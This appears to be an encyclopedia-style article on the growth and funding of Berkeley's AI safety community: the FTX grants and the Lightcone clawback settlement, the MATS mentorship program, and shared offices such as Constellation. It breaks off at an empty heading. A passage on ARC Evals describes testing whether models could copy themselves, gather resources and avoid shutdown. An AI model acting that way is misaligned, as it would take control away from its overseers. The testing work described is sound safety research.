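# The Berkeley AI safety scene's boom, 2022 to 2024

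## How the scene grew and who paid for it, 2021 to 2024

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. In the early 2020s one of its main centers was Berkeley, California. Between 2022 and 2024 the Berkeley scene gained training programs, shared offices and a campus for events. Part of the money came from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, public interest in AI jumped, and other funders paid for further growth. Some of the people who built the scene still disagree about whether it did good.

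### Berkeley before the boom

Three organizations were already in Berkeley before the boom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, worked on the theory of how a machine much smarter than people could be made safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley in 2016. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on clearer thinking. Berkeley also had the largest local group of the rationalist community, the social and intellectual circle that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many of its members also belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good.

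Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong, began to move into in-person work in mid-2021. LessWrong users kept telling the staff that they lacked collaborators and good feedback, which no website feature could provide, so Lightcone rented space in downtown Berkeley and opened the Lightcone Offices. Lightcone was formally a project of CFAR, an established charity that received and held money for it. This arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, later mattered in court.

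Most of this was field-building, meaning spending to increase the number and skill of people in a field rather than paying for the research itself. Before 2022 it depended on a few funders. The largest was Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which drew mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a rotating panel of recommenders decides once or twice a year who should get it. Individuals could also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants. The fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), counted 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 each, enough to support one person for some months.

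### How the Future Fund worked

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022, backed mainly by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Its interests included AI, pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers. The team set out to test new ways of giving away large sums quickly, and four months later Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, and four colleagues published the results so far. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported that the fund had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, through three routes.

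| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Part that went to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | about $31M | 60, about $11M |
| Open call | 69 | about $26M | 15, about $5M |
| Fund's own staff | 25 | about $73M | 1, about $5M |
| All | 262 | about $132M | 76, about $20M |

(The rounded figures do not quite add up.)

The fund's novel feature was its regrantors, more than 100 people who each got a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund expected them to know of promising people and projects its staff had never heard of. The staff screened each regrantor's recommendations for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, but otherwise presumed in their favor and usually approved them within 72 hours. A second group of more than 50 grant recommenders had no budgets, but they could submit recommendations on a simplified form, and the staff gave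 these some deference. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of that pay depended on whether the fund later backed the same projects itself.

The open call was more conventional, with three weeks for anyone to apply. More than 1,700 did, and the fund accepted 4% of them. The staff were lukewarm about the call because it had taken more than twice as much of their time per dollar as regranting and had drawn fewer new founders than they hoped. The remaining 25 grants, which the staff found and made themselves, made up more than half of all the money.

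Beckstead and colleagues liked regranting best, and estimated that about 80% of the money regrantors gave had gone to things the fund would probably have been happy to support anyway. The fund was assessing its own work after only four months, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. It planned a fuller review after the trial ended in the autumn.

Only about 15% of the Future Fund's money went to AI. Work on pandemics and other catastrophes got $30 million, and effective altruism itself got $34 million. AI received roughly a third of the regrantors' money, a fifth of the open call's, and 7% of what the staff gave directly. More than half of the AI money went through regrantors, who could spot a promising acquaintance and have a grant approved by the end of the week. This suited a dense social scene like Berkeley's unusually well. The categories overlap somewhat, since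 a grant filed under effective altruism could also have helped people who worked on AI.

Many of the grants were small, including over 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 each to university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. Up to $490,000 went to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week program that taught machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students.

The fund sorted its grants by subject, not by place, so it is harder to say how much of the money reached Berkeley. The largest clear case is Lightcone, which received about $4 million during 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, got $1.25 million. AI Impacts, a small Berkeley research group, got up to $250,000 to rerun a well-known survey in which AI researchers predict when machines will outperform people. The three together received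 about $5.5 million, some of it after the June update. Not every Berkeley grant was related to AI. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at UC Berkeley, and recommended paying Leach to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach turned down a law firm's offer.

FTX staff also encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and Lightcone started work on a campus without requiring that it ever break even. Open Philanthropy was spending more too. In September 2022 it recommended a grant of $4.5 million over two years to Lightcone for work such as the offices and LessWrong.

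### November 2022

In early November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held an unusually large share of its assets in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Fortune (2022) reported the same day that the Future Fund's whole team had quit over possible deception or dishonesty. The team said in a parting statement, which Fortune (2022) quoted three days later, that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund and expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its grants.

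Grantees now faced different problems depending on whether their grants had been paid and spent. Some had been promised money but not paid, and had perhaps signed a lease or hired someone in expectation of it. Others had been paid and still had the money, while a third group had already spent it.

The last two groups had to worry about clawbacks, a bankruptcy estate's legal demands for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. American law lets an estate recover payments a company made in the two years before its bankruptcy if it made them to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and didn't get fair value in exchange, as when it makes a donation. Since the Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, all the money it had given fell within the two years.

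In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC's staff wrote that ARC's $1.25 million grant from FTX belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers and creditors. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had handed it to the FTX estate, less legal and administrative costs. The staff explained that the decision was simple for ARC because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters ready to fill the gap. They thought the decision would be harder for a group that had already spent the money, especially on something it would not otherwise have done.

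Lightcone was such a group.

### Lightcone and the FTX estate

FTX's estate sued on May 13, 2024, in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware. The docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists four defendants: CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, the company that held Lightcone's new property, and FTX's own charitable foundation.

The estate said FTX sent $2 million in March 2022 and another $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October, for a total of $4.9 million, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024), a trade-press article that drew on the court filings and reporting by The Guardian. The transfers included $1 million toward the deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that Lightcone turned into its Lighthaven campus. The estate said the $1 million was a loan, due back once Lightcone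 had financing for the hotel, and that FTX's books had no record of repayment. Its lawyers also alleged "upon information and belief", the usual wording for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove, that much of a $1.5 million grant from October had gone into buying and renovating the hotel. They complained that CFAR had ignored their letters for months in 2023 and answered only after they went to court for documents.

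Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied at length on an EA forum. He counted about $4 million in grants plus the $1 million deposit, which was close to the other side's total. The two sides disagreed about what had happened to each part.

By Habryka's account, Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of the $4 million by the time FTX fell, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and LessWrong's sister site for technical research, the AI Alignment Forum. By early 2023 it had run out of money, and it stayed in the red until around the third quarter. Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy said no, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills.

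Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the deposit. FTX had paid it straight to a title company, which was to send it back after the sale. The sale closed on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the title company tried to return the $1 million, nobody at FTX was there to take it. Habryka assumed the title company still had it. His account is compatible with the estate's records, because a loan stuck with a third party would also look unpaid in FTX's books. It does complicate his statement, quoted by Protos, that "No FTX funds were used in the purchase of Lighthaven." The lasting money for the hotel was a $20 million loan from one of Tallinn's companies, but FTX's deposit helped secure the deal, even if everyone expected it to go back afterward. Each side also had something to gain from its version, since a link to a valuable building gave the estate an asset to pursue.

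The unanswered letters are the weakest part of Lightcone's case, as Habryka partly conceded. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and as far as he could recall, every one advised waiting because the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use whatever Lightcone told it. He later called the advice "kind of a mistake" and said that "my lawyer told me so" is a poor excuse for immoral behavior, though he didn't feel very guilty about it.

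Before the suit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer. One person replying to Habryka calculated that the offer came to 17.5 cents on the dollar, and doubted that Lightcone's ability to pay should decide what was fair. Another pointed out that Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several EA organizations, had paid the estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

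The underlying disagreement was about the law. A 1998 act of Congress protects charities from having to return many ordinary gifts from individuals, but it doesn't cover gifts from companies or foundations. Habryka thought it should. The objection in the same thread was that a firm that saw bankruptcy coming could then give its creditors' money to good causes, and that even this protection would not apply if the donor intended fraud. There was also a simpler moral argument that a charity that spent a tainted grant had at least got some good work out of it, while FTX's customers had got nothing. That seems right and supports paying something back, but it doesn't establish how much an organization with no money left should pay.

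In July 2024 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the $5 million claim "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). By the end of the year the parties had settled for $1.7 million. Lightcone describes this as around half of what it had received, though it is a little over 40% of $4 million in grants. Legal fees took another 15% or so, and the case took most of Habryka's energy for a year. The estate received more than twice what Lightcone had first offered.

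Lightcone did not have $1.7 million, so Tallinn and SFF's parent organization put up the money, largely as an advance on future giving. In effect, a different Berkeley funder paid for part of what FTX had bought in 2022. Tallinn expects to withhold half of each donation that SFF's process recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money totals $1.29 million, which would take about $2.6 million in recommendations.

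### Who paid afterward

Open Philanthropy could have replaced the lost money at once, but in November 2022 it paused most of its funding for work on the long-term future, which included AI risk. It still honored existing commitments and considered urgent requests. It then invited applications from Future Fund grantees, both those who had never been paid and those who wanted to set money aside for creditors. Open Philanthropy reported that $753,162 of this help went to individuals who had to change their plans, a small sum compared with what had been lost. Longterm Wiki's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*, a summary of an April 2023 news story, describes projects that had been canceled and organizations that were still unsure of their future five months after the collapse.

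Activity on LessWrong rose to a peak in 2023. Lightcone credits the rise mainly to ChatGPT and to two widely read pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them in Time magazine. Much of the growth in Berkeley now happened at organizations other than Lightcone, including MATS, a mentorship program for new researchers, and Constellation, a shared workspace.

EA itself was moving in the same direction. EA Global, the movement's main conference series, held a general conference in the Bay Area in February 2023. For the February 2024 conference there, the organizers chose the theme of global catastrophic risks. This is a loose measure of interest in AI, since the theme covered pandemics and nuclear war as well.

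Funding returned, but not for everyone. In October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years. Open Philanthropy (2023) earmarked $2.59 million of this for LessWrong and for exploring new projects, and labeled the remaining $370,000 an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Then in 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of causes. These made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in most of the areas it already supported. One of the causes it dropped was rationalist community-building. Lightcone found that Open Philanthropy could no longer direct Good Ventures money to a group that did almost any of this work, even if the case for funding the group rested on something else. Lightcone was mentioned as one of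 the groups cut off in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, said its decision to withdraw was "not reflective of the value of their work." Habryka attributes it to concern about reputation. In a podcast introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025), he argued that Moskovitz had grown more worried about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had constrained Open Philanthropy's staff. Lightcone adds that most of the staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. Habryka had dealt with these people for years and was in a position to know, but his organization had also just lost its grant, and a donor's fear of bad press is easier to accept than a donor's lower opinion of the work. The October 2023 exit grant fits Habryka's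 dates, but it could also have been an ordinary way to end support for the Lightcone Offices, which had closed earlier that year.

Lightcone estimates, very roughly, that its three big funders, FTX, Open Philanthropy and SFF, had each provided a third of its funding. FTX and Open Philanthropy were now gone, and half of SFF's third was going toward the settlement, which by that estimate left a sixth. SFF could not easily make up the difference, because about half of its recommenders were friends of Lightcone's staff or otherwise too close to Lightcone to vote on its funding. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) lists a $513,500 grant from Tallinn to Lightcone for general support in SFF's 2024 round, though the site's automatic check only partly confirmed the record.

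Individual donors kept Lightcone going. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $1 million each. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone's budget still fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million, partly because it no longer ran the offices. Habryka donated about $300,000 at the end of 2023 to keep it running. For much of 2024 its staff worked for about half their normal salaries, and Habryka took none. At the end of that year Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and was asking LessWrong's readers for $3 million.

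## The case for the training programs, and the objection that they supply AI companies

MATS kept growing while Lightcone lost most of its funders. The program pairs new researchers with established ones, brings them to Berkeley for about two months and covers their costs. Its organizers thought that AI safety had far too few researchers and that capable people who wanted to join had trouble finding teachers. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of 60 equaled 12% of it. Few of those 500 had time to recruit students, house them and manage their projects. MATS does that work for the researchers who teach, and they get help with their research and practice at supervising.

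The organizers' case also depends on speed. A PhD takes about five years, while a MATS scholar starts a research project within weeks. Thomas Larsen, a scholar in summer 2022, estimated that he learned more than three times as fast at MATS as he would have by studying alone, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. He wasn't comparing MATS with a PhD, and many scholars did both. In winter 2023-24, 28% of them had a PhD or were working on one.

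### How MATS worked

The program began in late 2021 as a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, was the only mentor. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant finished by explaining and extending a piece of research from a list Hubinger had picked.

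Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for this first program and about $1 million for the second. For the third, it recommended $2.05 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, and $1.54 million to the charity AI Safety Support. Together, these two grants come to about $62,000 for each of the third cohort's 58 scholars. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) dates the larger grant to November 2022, the month FTX failed, so MATS was expanding while many Future Fund grantees were looking for replacement money.

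The program was still called SERI MATS in April 2023. By that autumn MATS was advertising itself as "previously SERI MATS", and it is now an independent charity. Its tie to Stanford had always been fairly loose, since the scholars worked in Berkeley and these grants went to other nonprofits.

The table starts with the first full-scale cohort and adds two recent ones for comparison. The figures come from the organizers' retrospectives and from MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Winter 2023*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

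| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022-23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

(The winter 2023-24 retrospective gives 20 mentors in its summary but 23 in its main text. A sixth cohort followed in summer 2024, for which MATS had lined up about 39 mentors.)

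MATS chooses its mentors first, then divides the places for scholars among them. Its leaders ask how much a researcher's work might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what experts they trust think of it, and what the person would do without MATS. They try to back a range of approaches in case some fail, and because the program is so large relative to the field, they worry about tilting it toward one kind of research. The organizers still described mentors' time as their main limit, but in both summer 2023 and the following winter, MATS also could not afford all the scholars its mentors would have taken.

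Applicants apply to particular mentors and answer those mentors' questions, which are often hard. Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported that 461 people applied in summer 2023 and 69 got in. One mentor turned everyone down. The organizers accepted that the demanding process would put off some promising people, because they expected a few exceptional scholars to account for most of the program's value. The next winter they added a programming test for some applicants. Of the scholars admitted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

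The training phase was the weakest part of MATS in 2023. Scholars were supposed to take a four-session online course, but about a quarter attended no sessions and only 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading instead, and some had told their scholars not to bother with the course. MATS dropped it the next winter. Neel Nanda, a mentor at Google DeepMind who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ran a more serious training phase for his own applicants. Thirty people spent about a month on lectures, reading groups and a research sprint in pairs. Nanda took ten of them on to Berkeley, mostly based on their work in the sprint.

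The research phase lasted eight weeks in summer 2023 and about ten the following winter. The summer scholars mostly worked in an office next to Constellation, and the winter ones at Lighthaven. Lightcone had hosted MATS scholars before, and Ben Pace of Lightcone later complained about that. About a quarter of the summer scholars chose their projects freely, while another quarter picked from a list or took a project their mentor assigned. Halfway through, each wrote a plan that named a way AI could cause a disaster and explained how the project might help prevent it. At the end they gave ten-minute talks.

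Mentors spent little time with their scholars, a median of two hours a week in winter 2023-24. MATS staff filled some of the gap with weekly check-ins, which they summarized for the mentors. Scholars also learned from each other. In a later survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, while 72% said the same of mentorship. That suggests the stay in Berkeley mattered as much as the teaching.

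Scholars who wanted to continue could apply for a four-month extension. In summer 2023, 33 applied and 25 got in, and most of those went to a shared office in London. MATS considered whether applicants had won money from outside funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, partly because this gave it an independent assessment of their work. The extension grew to 36 scholars for April to July 2024, and MATS found that 75% of them published something, counting blog posts and code as well as papers.

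MATS scholars received $40 an hour in summer 2023. Alumni then told MATS that they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% said they would have come for nothing. MATS and AI Safety Support, which paid the stipends, cut the rate to $30, freeing enough money for about 18 more scholars. The organizers acknowledged that they had surveyed only people for whom the old rate was high enough.

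Pay has since gone back up. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing, food, travel and $24,000 of computing. The program now runs three times a year, and 631 people have taken part since 2021. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, and a language model did the first round of screening.

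### Bootcamps and the university

Redwood Research, the Berkeley nonprofit that first ran Constellation, tried shorter and more technical training. In 2022 it held MLAB, a three-week machine learning bootcamp, twice. Participants programmed in pairs and built parts of modern AI systems from scratch, including the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Unlike MATS, MLAB did not expect participants to know the basics of AI safety already. It taught engineering skills, which a good programmer could pick up in a few weeks without a research mentor.

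Redwood followed MLAB in the winter of 2022-23 with REMIX, a research sprint on interpretability. Participants tried to explain how a small language model did a particular task, then tested the explanation by swapping out internal activity that should not matter if the explanation was right. The model's behavior should then have stayed about the same. Redwood later turned from interpretability to AI control, the study of how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Neither program became a regular event, but ARENA, a London bootcamp that built on MLAB's exercises, was a successor of sorts to MLAB.

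The university route was slower. CHAI's PhD students had to get through UC Berkeley's ordinary admissions and then spend years on a degree, though CHAI also took interns for a few months at a time. A student group, the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, helped people start earlier. In spring 2023 it ran SPAR, a program in which students did part-time research with a mentor during the semester. SPAR later spread well beyond Berkeley, and at least 13 people have moved directly between it and MATS.

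Researchers moved between these routes, so it is hard to credit any one of them with a researcher's career. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS scholar in summer 2022, started a PhD at CHAI afterward and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. CHAI, MATS and Hubinger, who mentored Treutlein, could all reasonably claim some of the credit.

### Where the alumni went

In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 72 replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently. (Alignment means getting AI systems to act as their makers or users intend.) Only one person, or 1.4%, reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make AI more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it after finding that some of the people counted were outside the scope of the survey or had replied too late. Including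 the late replies would have made the figure about 4%.

The larger problem is that only 46% of the alumni replied. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be working on alignment. The true share working on alignment could have been anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who skipped the survey were, to about 90%, if all of them were. It was probably well above the bottom of that range, since MATS now puts the share for everyone who finished before 2026 at 75%. Some of the independent researchers may not have wanted to be independent. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

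Even a perfect count of where people went would not show what MATS changed. The program admits people who already want to work on AI safety and have beaten several other applicants to a place, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. Their own guesses give some idea of how many. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of the 2023-24 scholars said alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said alignment research with a mentor. This is decent evidence that mentors were scarce, but it also means that more than a third of the scholars expected to be doing alignment research regardless.

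In a 2025 MATS survey of its alumni, 32 people credited the program with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better résumé may only help one applicant get a job that another would have done nearly as well. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey and suggested reading the results as an upper bound.

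A better test would compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed admission. MATS now scores many of its applicants centrally, so it could compare the careers of people on either side of a cutoff over a few years. That comparison would still not measure the research progress that mentors gave up. In winter 2023-24, 95% of mentors said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own research. Rocket and colleagues conceded after summer 2023 that some scholars would probably never do work valuable enough to justify the mentoring.

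The organizations that alumni started are more persuasive evidence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explained that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could watch each other work for months before committing to anything. Other alumni founded Timaeus and Leap Labs. Even if only a few of these groups would not have existed otherwise, they could matter more than the average scholar's career, as the organizers had roughly expected.

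### Training staff for AI companies

Nina Panickssery came to MATS in summer 2023 and worked with Hubinger, who had moved to Anthropic by then. Her MATS research led to a prize-winning paper on steering a language model by adjusting its internal activity. She then joined Anthropic and has since mentored MATS scholars. The program's supporters think this is what should happen. Critics object that a charity is training staff for the companies building the technology it worries about.

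One version of the objection is that some scholars will end up doing capabilities research. MATS replied in 2023 that most of its scholars were already graduate students in technical subjects and would have gone into AI anyway. It also argued that it paid much less than an industry internship, which put off people who were mainly after money. It guessed that one additional typical safety researcher was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, reasoning that much capabilities work was pointless and safety had more easy problems left.

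A member of the MATS team later raised that guess to about 100, but reported that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by only eight to one. That is a much larger share in capabilities than one person in 72. Even so, MATS does more good than harm unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. Some of the capabilities researchers would also have taken those jobs without MATS.

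This arithmetic counts every safety job at an AI company as a gain, but other critics disagree. They argue that making today's models behave better also makes them easier to sell, and may do little to control models much smarter than people. The companies can also afford to hire whomever they like. When MATS asked its winter 2023-24 scholars which organizations they wanted at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One critic who worked on AI policy thought government institutes and independent groups needed the help more. The critic added that MATS could not treat its scholars' preferences as a given, because it had chosen both the scholars and the mentors.

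The organizers replied that they had tried. They approached 25 AI governance researchers before the summer 2024 cohort, but only seven were interested. A mentor from Google DeepMind, who admitted he was biased, defended the companies' safety teams. He said that whoever builds extremely capable AI had better have excellent alignment researchers, and that some research requires access to the newest models. He also thought that inexperienced people usually learn more in a job than by founding an organization.

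The two sides also argued about what motivated the scholars. Mentors had rated 85% of that winter's cohort at 6 out of 10 or higher for how much they cared about good outcomes from AI. A critic pointed out that many of these mentors had themselves chosen to work at AI companies. MATS then split the ratings and found that company mentors had given their scholars an average of 7.3, against 8.0 from everyone else. MATS suggested that company mentors might be stricter judges, or that their scholars might care less. The critic thought the second explanation much more likely. Because each mentor rated different people, we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

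Habryka has since claimed that by the end of a MATS program, half the participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought this was partly true, but said most participants were very concerned. Others in the same discussion questioned whether this matters, since a good engineer can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction. That is true, but MATS has no say over where its alumni work, so their motives are mostly what keeps them in safety once a company offers them other work. With about 18 applicants for every place in summer 2026, MATS could probably select more strictly for motivation without giving up much skill.

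## The case for gathering researchers in shared offices

MATS alumni were slightly more likely to credit their peers than their mentors. Supporters of shared offices think experienced researchers also benefit from having peers around. Much of what people know in a young field is unpublished, such as half-finished results, failed experiments and who might be about to leave a job. A researcher at the next table can hear about these months before they become public, if they ever do, and can point out a mistake while it is still easy to fix. Researchers can also easily find collaborators over lunch. New groups may gain the most, since they can use someone else's office and contacts while they hire their first staff.

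The argument is stronger in AI safety because the technology changes so quickly. In a late 2025 Transformer article, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Conferences also bring researchers together for only a few days. In its *Operations Coordinator* job notice, Constellation contrasted itself with a conference because its space runs continuously.

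### Constellation

Redwood Research, which started in 2021, created Constellation, a shared office where groups concerned with humanity's long-term future could share knowledge and work together. People from ARC, MIRI and Open Philanthropy often worked there. By early 2023 the office covered about 30,000 square feet, and some OpenAI staff used it too.

Open Philanthropy paid for most of this office space. According to Good Ventures' *Constellation*, it recommended $3 million in May 2023 for Constellation's office, which people from roughly 20 organizations were using, though Open Philanthropy dates the grant to June. Constellation was then a project of Redwood Research, and it later became an independent nonprofit that remained close to Redwood. Nate Thomas, who cofounded Redwood and ran it for its first two years, became Constellation's chief executive while chairing Redwood's board, according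 to Redwood.

As Constellation grew, it did more than rent out desks. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation programmatic activities and operating expenses* describes two grants totaling $16.75 million for research, workshops, fellowships and running costs. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation general support* describes another $3.2 million in funding. Including the 2023 grant, this funding comes to about $23 million, more than five times what Lightcone received from FTX.

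Constellation's *Programs* describes two fellowships that last three to six months. The Astra Fellowship is a mentorship program much like MATS, and the Visiting Fellowship brings people who already work on AI safety to Berkeley. An incubator gives founders four months of funding and help with operations. Constellation also holds weekly talks and occasional larger events, including a workshop on AI policy in August 2024.

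The number of organizations has barely changed since 2023. A visitor in December 2025 heard there were 15 to 20, many of them small. According to a listing for that winter's *Visiting Fellow* program, there were over 100 researchers and staff. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406* that the building "hosts much of the Bay Area AI safety ecosystem." By October 2026 Constellation had more than 30 staff of its own, including an executive chef, and was helping to run fellowships for Anthropic and OpenAI.

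### FAR.AI and the tenants of the Lightcone Offices

Berkeley's other shared office for AI safety belongs to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Adam Gleave founded in July 2022. FAR.AI tries several lines of research at once and expands those that look most promising. Its researchers found weaknesses in Go programs that play better than any human. This matters for safety because a system that is superhuman overall can still fail badly against an opponent who knows its weaknesses. They also trained language models on written feedback and studied tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers by December 2023, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023).

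FAR.AI opened its office, FAR Labs, in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month Lightcone planned to close its own offices there. A commenter on Lightcone's announcement, *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices*, said they understood that the groups using the old space had raised money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. The timing and location suggest that some of these groups moved to FAR Labs.

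FAR Labs had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations, when it invited applications that autumn, according to FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. By December it had 40. Its tenants included MATS and AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy supported the office with $280,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. That was a small sum compared with Constellation's grants.

Researchers evidently wanted to keep sharing an office, since they replaced the one they lost, but people are more likely to want an office when a donor pays the rent. FAR Labs now lets visitors stay free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover its running costs. People who stay longer presumably think the space is worth the price, although many of them may be paying with grants from the same few donors.

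### How ARC Evals became METR

ARC Evals shows what a new organization could get from this arrangement. Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021. Most of ARC's work was theoretical, such as studying how to get an AI system to report knowledge that its ordinary output doesn't reveal. Beth Barnes ran ARC Evals, a more practical project within ARC. A version of the project's website from before it was renamed METR lists Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy as advisers.

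The project tested whether AI models had become capable of something dangerous. Barnes explained in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that the team was asking whether anyone could get a model to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A language model on its own only produces text, so the team wrote a small amount of code that let the model run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. They also gave it tools for using a computer and the internet, and trained it further to use them well. This training mattered because a model that fails at first might succeed after someone has worked on it for a while.

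ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and ARC published an update on the work on March 17, 2023. Neither model could yet survive on its own. Later that year, ARC Evals announced that it was leaving ARC to become a separate nonprofit, and it took the name METR. It had also helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises not to train a larger model past some level of capability until it meets a matching safety standard. METR reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all credit or endorse this work in their safety frameworks.

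In a 2023 forum comment, Barnes described two ways the Berkeley scene had helped ARC Evals. Constellation had given the team an office while it was getting started, so it didn't have to find one. Redwood's training programs and its pool of applicants and former staff had been the team's largest source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people on trial. Barnes added that she was socially very close to Redwood and not really impartial.

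This is more specific than most praise for the offices, but ARC Evals could have rented a room elsewhere in Berkeley. Its recruits came through Redwood, which might have trained them without running a shared office. ARC gave the project its first home and advice from Christiano. Barnes had also worked at a leading AI company, which probably did more than the office to persuade companies to share unreleased models. Constellation likely saved the team some months of distraction, but it is harder to believe that METR would not exist without it.

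METR stayed at Constellation, though. After its name change, it was still hiring for jobs there and fairly strongly preferred technical staff who could work there in person. This suggests that it wanted more than a temporary home.

### What people credit to the offices

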